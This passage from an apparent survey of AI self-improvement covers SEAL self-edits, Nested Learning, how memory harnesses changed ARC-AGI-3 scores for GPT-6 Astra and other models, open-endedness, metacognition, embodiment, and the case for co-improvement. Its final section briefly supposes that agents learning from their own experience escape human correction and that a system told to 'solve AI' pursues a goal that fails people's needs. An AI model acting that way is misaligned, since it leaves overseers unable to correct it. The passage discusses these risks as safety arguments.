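| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Rereading the passage taught the model almost nothing, while working out its implications helped considerably. SEAL also learned to write better lessons than its original version, so it could learn more from a passage it had never seen. This is a small change in range by the definition used here. But the trained model's lessons were also longer, which gave it more material to practise on. Asking the original model to rewrite the passage in several ways scored 49.4%, better than SEAL's trained lists of implications. Training the model with that instruction raised the score to 55.6%.

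The model could already understand these passages when they were in its context, so it would probably have answered the questions better with a saved copy than after any of the updates. Storing knowledge in the weights is more useful when there is too much of it to fit in the context, or when the model needs it but cannot identify what to look up.

In a second experiment, a smaller model chose the settings for its own training on visual puzzles. After practice, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. The researchers tested it on only eight puzzles, which they had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings.

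SEAL doesn't solve catastrophic forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse but didn't collapse. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that measures how much each self-edit would damage old knowledge, then rejects or weakens the harmful ones. The gate protects only the knowledge it tests, so a system with broad knowledge would need equally broad tests.

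### Parts that learn at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) redesigns the network itself. It compares current language models to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new long-term ones. In a transformer, attention takes in every new word, while the layers that store knowledge from training stay fixed, and nothing changes at a speed in between.

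Their solution is a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. If $g_i$ is the correction that step $i$ suggests for a block's weights $\theta_\ell$, the block adds up its corrections and applies them every $C_\ell$ steps:

$$\theta_\ell \leftarrow \theta_\ell - \eta_\ell \sum_{i=t-C_\ell+1}^{t} g_i$$

Here $\eta_\ell$ sets the size of the change. With intervals of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the fastest block changes 1,000 times for each change to the slowest. It can adapt to a conversation, and a slower block may still hold what it overwrites. In some versions, training also links the blocks' starting weights, so the faster blocks can recover lost knowledge.

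A model called Hope combines these blocks with a component that learns its own update rule. Behrouz and colleagues tested it on learning a new language, sorting items into categories that arrive a few at a time, and answering questions about new documents. They describe the results as promising. The design makes forgetting less likely but can't rule it out, because the slow blocks also change and have limited room. The three remedies could work together, with notes for facts that must be exact and weights for skills the system uses constantly.

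### Two scores for one model

For the most capable models, the clearest evidence about memory comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that give the player no instructions. The player has to discover the rules by acting. The score for each level, as *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) gives it, is

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{a_{\text{human}}}{a_{\text{agent}}}\right)^2\right)$$

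where each $a$ is a number of actions. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore scores 0.25.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% with one way of managing its memory and 99.9% with another. The first, the Standard harness, kept the record of the game and the model's visible replies, including any notes it wrote. It discarded the model's private reasoning and dropped the oldest turns once the record got too long. The second, the Provider Adapter, kept the private reasoning between turns and summarised long histories. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the rows of this table are a fairer comparison.

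| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with better memory and no private reasoning than with worse memory and the most private reasoning. In the Standard harness, it also did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model that can't reason privately has to put its thoughts in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

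OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and summarised its history. It also wrote about a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to work out the game again before every move. OpenAI had an interest in explaining a low score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the explanation.

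The two harnesses differ in several ways. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, separated these differences using another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four games. The average score was 9.2 in the Standard harness and 71.8 in the Provider Adapter. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them, with no other change, raised the Standard score to 63.1. Most of the benefit may therefore come from an ordinary written summary. But Lencevicius picked games with a large gap and counted one run of each, and two runs with identical settings on one game scored 58 and 18.

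His other experiment shows when memory matters. A model had to use a fact it had seen much earlier, after the harness had dropped that part of the conversation. It succeeded every time when it could look the fact up again, but in 7.5% of cases when it couldn't, which is no better than guessing among ten options. An agent can't look up much of what it learns in an unfamiliar game, because it worked those things out itself.

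### Whether the scaffold's memory is part of the mind

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives one answer in its title. Astra's weights were the same in both tests, so the model can't have been a different mind in each. On this view, the scaffold is equipment, like a violin, which a violinist needs in order to perform but which isn't part of the violinist's skill. ARC Prize likewise uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games with it.

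The other answer is that the Adapter gave Astra no information about the games. It only returned the model's own earlier reasoning, so taking it away is more like causing amnesia than removing a tool. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he learns in a notebook and relies on it as others rely on memory. They similarly argued that the notebook is part of his mind, because it is always available and he trusts it automatically. The Adapter's store of reasoning meets those conditions at least as well as Otto's notebook.

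The second answer fits better with the idea of a cognitive architecture, which includes a system's memories wherever they are stored. Under that answer, permanently turning on the Adapter counts as cognitive evolution by the definition used here, even though engineers rather than Astra made the change. It lets earlier reasoning reach later decisions, which changes what the whole system can learn from a limited number of moves. Readers who think a change of settings shouldn't count can restrict the claim to the model, in which case nothing evolved.

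An agent can also make such changes itself. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* used these games to test agents that could revise their own memory, and others that could also revise their skills and tools. It reports clear benefits from letting the harness evolve.

Astra also came close to creating new units. ARC Prize found that its notes used a compact notation it had invented for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of moves. In another harness, it wrote small libraries of programs for individual games. These helped it learn the game it was playing. To count as a lasting change, they would have to persist after the game and help it learn others.

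### A supply of new problems

A system with perfect memory would soon learn nothing more from a fixed set of problems, so it would need an open-ended source of new ones. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Edward Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if it keeps producing results that are both novel and learnable to an observer.

Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the average error an observer makes in predicting result $T$ after seeing the first $t$ results. The stream is novel if there is always a later result that is harder to predict:

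$$\ell(t,T') > \ell(t,T) \quad \text{for some } T' > T$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the stream makes a given result easier to predict:

$$\ell(t',T) < \ell(t,T) \quad \text{for some } t' \text{ between } t \text{ and } T$$

A clock is learnable but soon stops being novel. A stream of random digits is unpredictable, but watching it longer doesn't help anyone predict the next digit. Mathematics has been both novel and learnable for people for centuries, since new theorems surprise mathematicians, who can still learn to understand them.

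Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. If its results become too difficult for people to learn from, the system is no longer open-ended for people, even if another machine can still learn from them. Novelty and learnability also don't guarantee variety, because a system could produce endless new results in one narrow subject. Once researchers choose an observer, they can test whether a system is open-ended by measuring how well that observer predicts its results.

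For self-improvement, the most important observer is the system itself, because it has to learn from what it produces. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether a system can be its own observer. Absolute Zero comes close by rewarding a model for setting problems that it solves only occasionally. But a system that judges novelty by itself may keep rediscovering what others already know, and if its memory is poor, it may treat the same problem as new each time.

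### Who chooses what to learn

Tennison Liu and Mihaela van der Schaar argue in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) that a system must take charge of its own learning. People do this when they notice a weakness, decide how to work on it and later check whether the practice helped. Liu and van der Schaar divide the ability into three components:

- *Metacognitive knowledge* is an assessment of what the system can do, what a task demands and which ways of learning are available.
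- *Metacognitive planning* is deciding what to learn and how.
- *Metacognitive evaluation* is reflecting on how the learning went, in order to learn better next time.

They argue that in most current systems a fixed loop designed by people performs these functions. Such a loop works while its tasks resemble the ones its designers had in mind, but it can't adapt when the system moves beyond those tasks. The table shows who makes the main choices in four of the systems described so far.

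| System | What to learn | How to learn it | How to judge the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-training loop | People | People | A checker people chose |
| Absolute Zero | The model, within one kind of problem | People | Running the code |
| SEAL | People | Partly the model | Questions people supplied |
| Hyperagents | People | Partly the agents | Tests people supplied, plus the agents' own notes |

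AlphaZero improved at games with fixed rules without assessing or changing its own training procedure, so the paper's word "require" is too strong for such games. The argument is stronger for a general-purpose system, whose designers can't predict everything it will need to learn. According to the paper, many of the ingredients already exist in today's agents, and self-improvement has the most potential when people and agents carefully share the work of assessing and changing how the agents learn.

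Chen and colleagues divide the work of choosing research directions into deciding which ideas deserve to be checked and checking whether those ideas are good. Stronger verifiers would help only with the checking. Chen and colleagues also mention a failure called "scientific amnesia", in which a system's results improve from one research campaign to the next but it accumulates no knowledge about how to do research. Liu and van der Schaar's third component would preserve such knowledge.

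### Whether growth needs the physical world

Some researchers think the problems must eventually come from outside the system. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argue that human data will soon stop producing large gains in important fields. They want agents to learn from long streams of their own actions and the consequences. Zweiger and colleagues cite a forecast that the largest models will have trained on all public human-written text by 2028.

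Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that text describes too little of the world, and that an intelligent machine needs a world model, which predicts how a situation will change and what an action will do. He expects machines to learn this model mostly from sensory data such as video. He has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as a large language model's training text contains. But this comparison counts bytes, and successive moments of vision are so alike that most of the visual bytes add little information.

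Both arguments, like Bentley's call for real-world testing, support only the claim that a system needs contact with something that can prove it wrong. Neither argument establishes that an AI needs a body, because much of the experience Silver and Sutton have in mind can be digital, and a system can watch video without acting.

Mathematics and software provide that contact without a body. *From AGI to ASI* reports that AI systems have recently produced a proof about the breakdown of solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. They have also converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. The supply of such problems has no obvious end. According to the paper, training on interactions in simulations and the real world may overcome a shortage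 of data fairly smoothly.

As the argument from information theory implied, these successes don't extend to facts that no rules determine, such as how a new material behaves when heated. But a person or an automated laboratory could measure that and report the result to the AI. Physical action therefore seems necessary for some kinds of knowledge, but not for growth in general.

Physical learning has its own drawbacks. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Improves the Robot?* that a robot has only a partial, noisy record of what happened, so it can be hard to tell why an attempt failed. A mistake can also break the robot or hurt a person. Zhou and colleagues count a robot as recursively self-improving only if each new version of its improvement procedure beats the last in what amounts to a swap test, and they found no published system that had demonstrated this.

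Capable general models have made robots better at individual tasks. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) finds that Astra can score nearly perfectly on many isolated tests when it has a strong harness and enough attempts. It still has difficulty transferring what it learned to other tasks and recovering from failures. Those abilities would let robots build on their physical experience, so the high scores are weak evidence that robots will soon improve themselves.

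### The case for keeping people in the loop

If agents learn mainly from their own experience, people have fewer chances to correct them. Weston and Foerster (2025), both researchers at Meta, quote Silver and Sutton's own admission of this in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. The paper proposes an alternative called "co-improvement", in which people and AI systems do AI research together and each makes the other better at it.

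Weston and Foerster argue that people and AI systems working together would make progress faster as well as more safely. Past advances combined new methods with new data, as when a large collection of labelled photographs made a better image classifier possible, and people found these combinations only after many failed attempts. Because people and AI systems are currently good at different things, they should find the next combination sooner together than either would alone. Working together would also let people notice when a system was pursuing the wrong goal, since a machine told to "solve AI" might do so in a way that didn't meet people's needs. Weston and Foerster therefore want developers to measure and train the skills of a good research partner, such as helping to choose a problem or design an experiment, much as they have done for programming.

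The argument about speed may not hold for long. Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects, and a project that waits for human decisions can't go faster than the people making them. They offer no experiment comparing the two approaches. The argument about safety doesn't depend on speed, but it requires people to understand what they are approving. An engineer who has to review a thousand changes a day, or a change based on concepts nobody has explained to her, provides little protection. People would have more influence if they kept control of which problems a system works on and how it judges success, even after they stopped checking each change.
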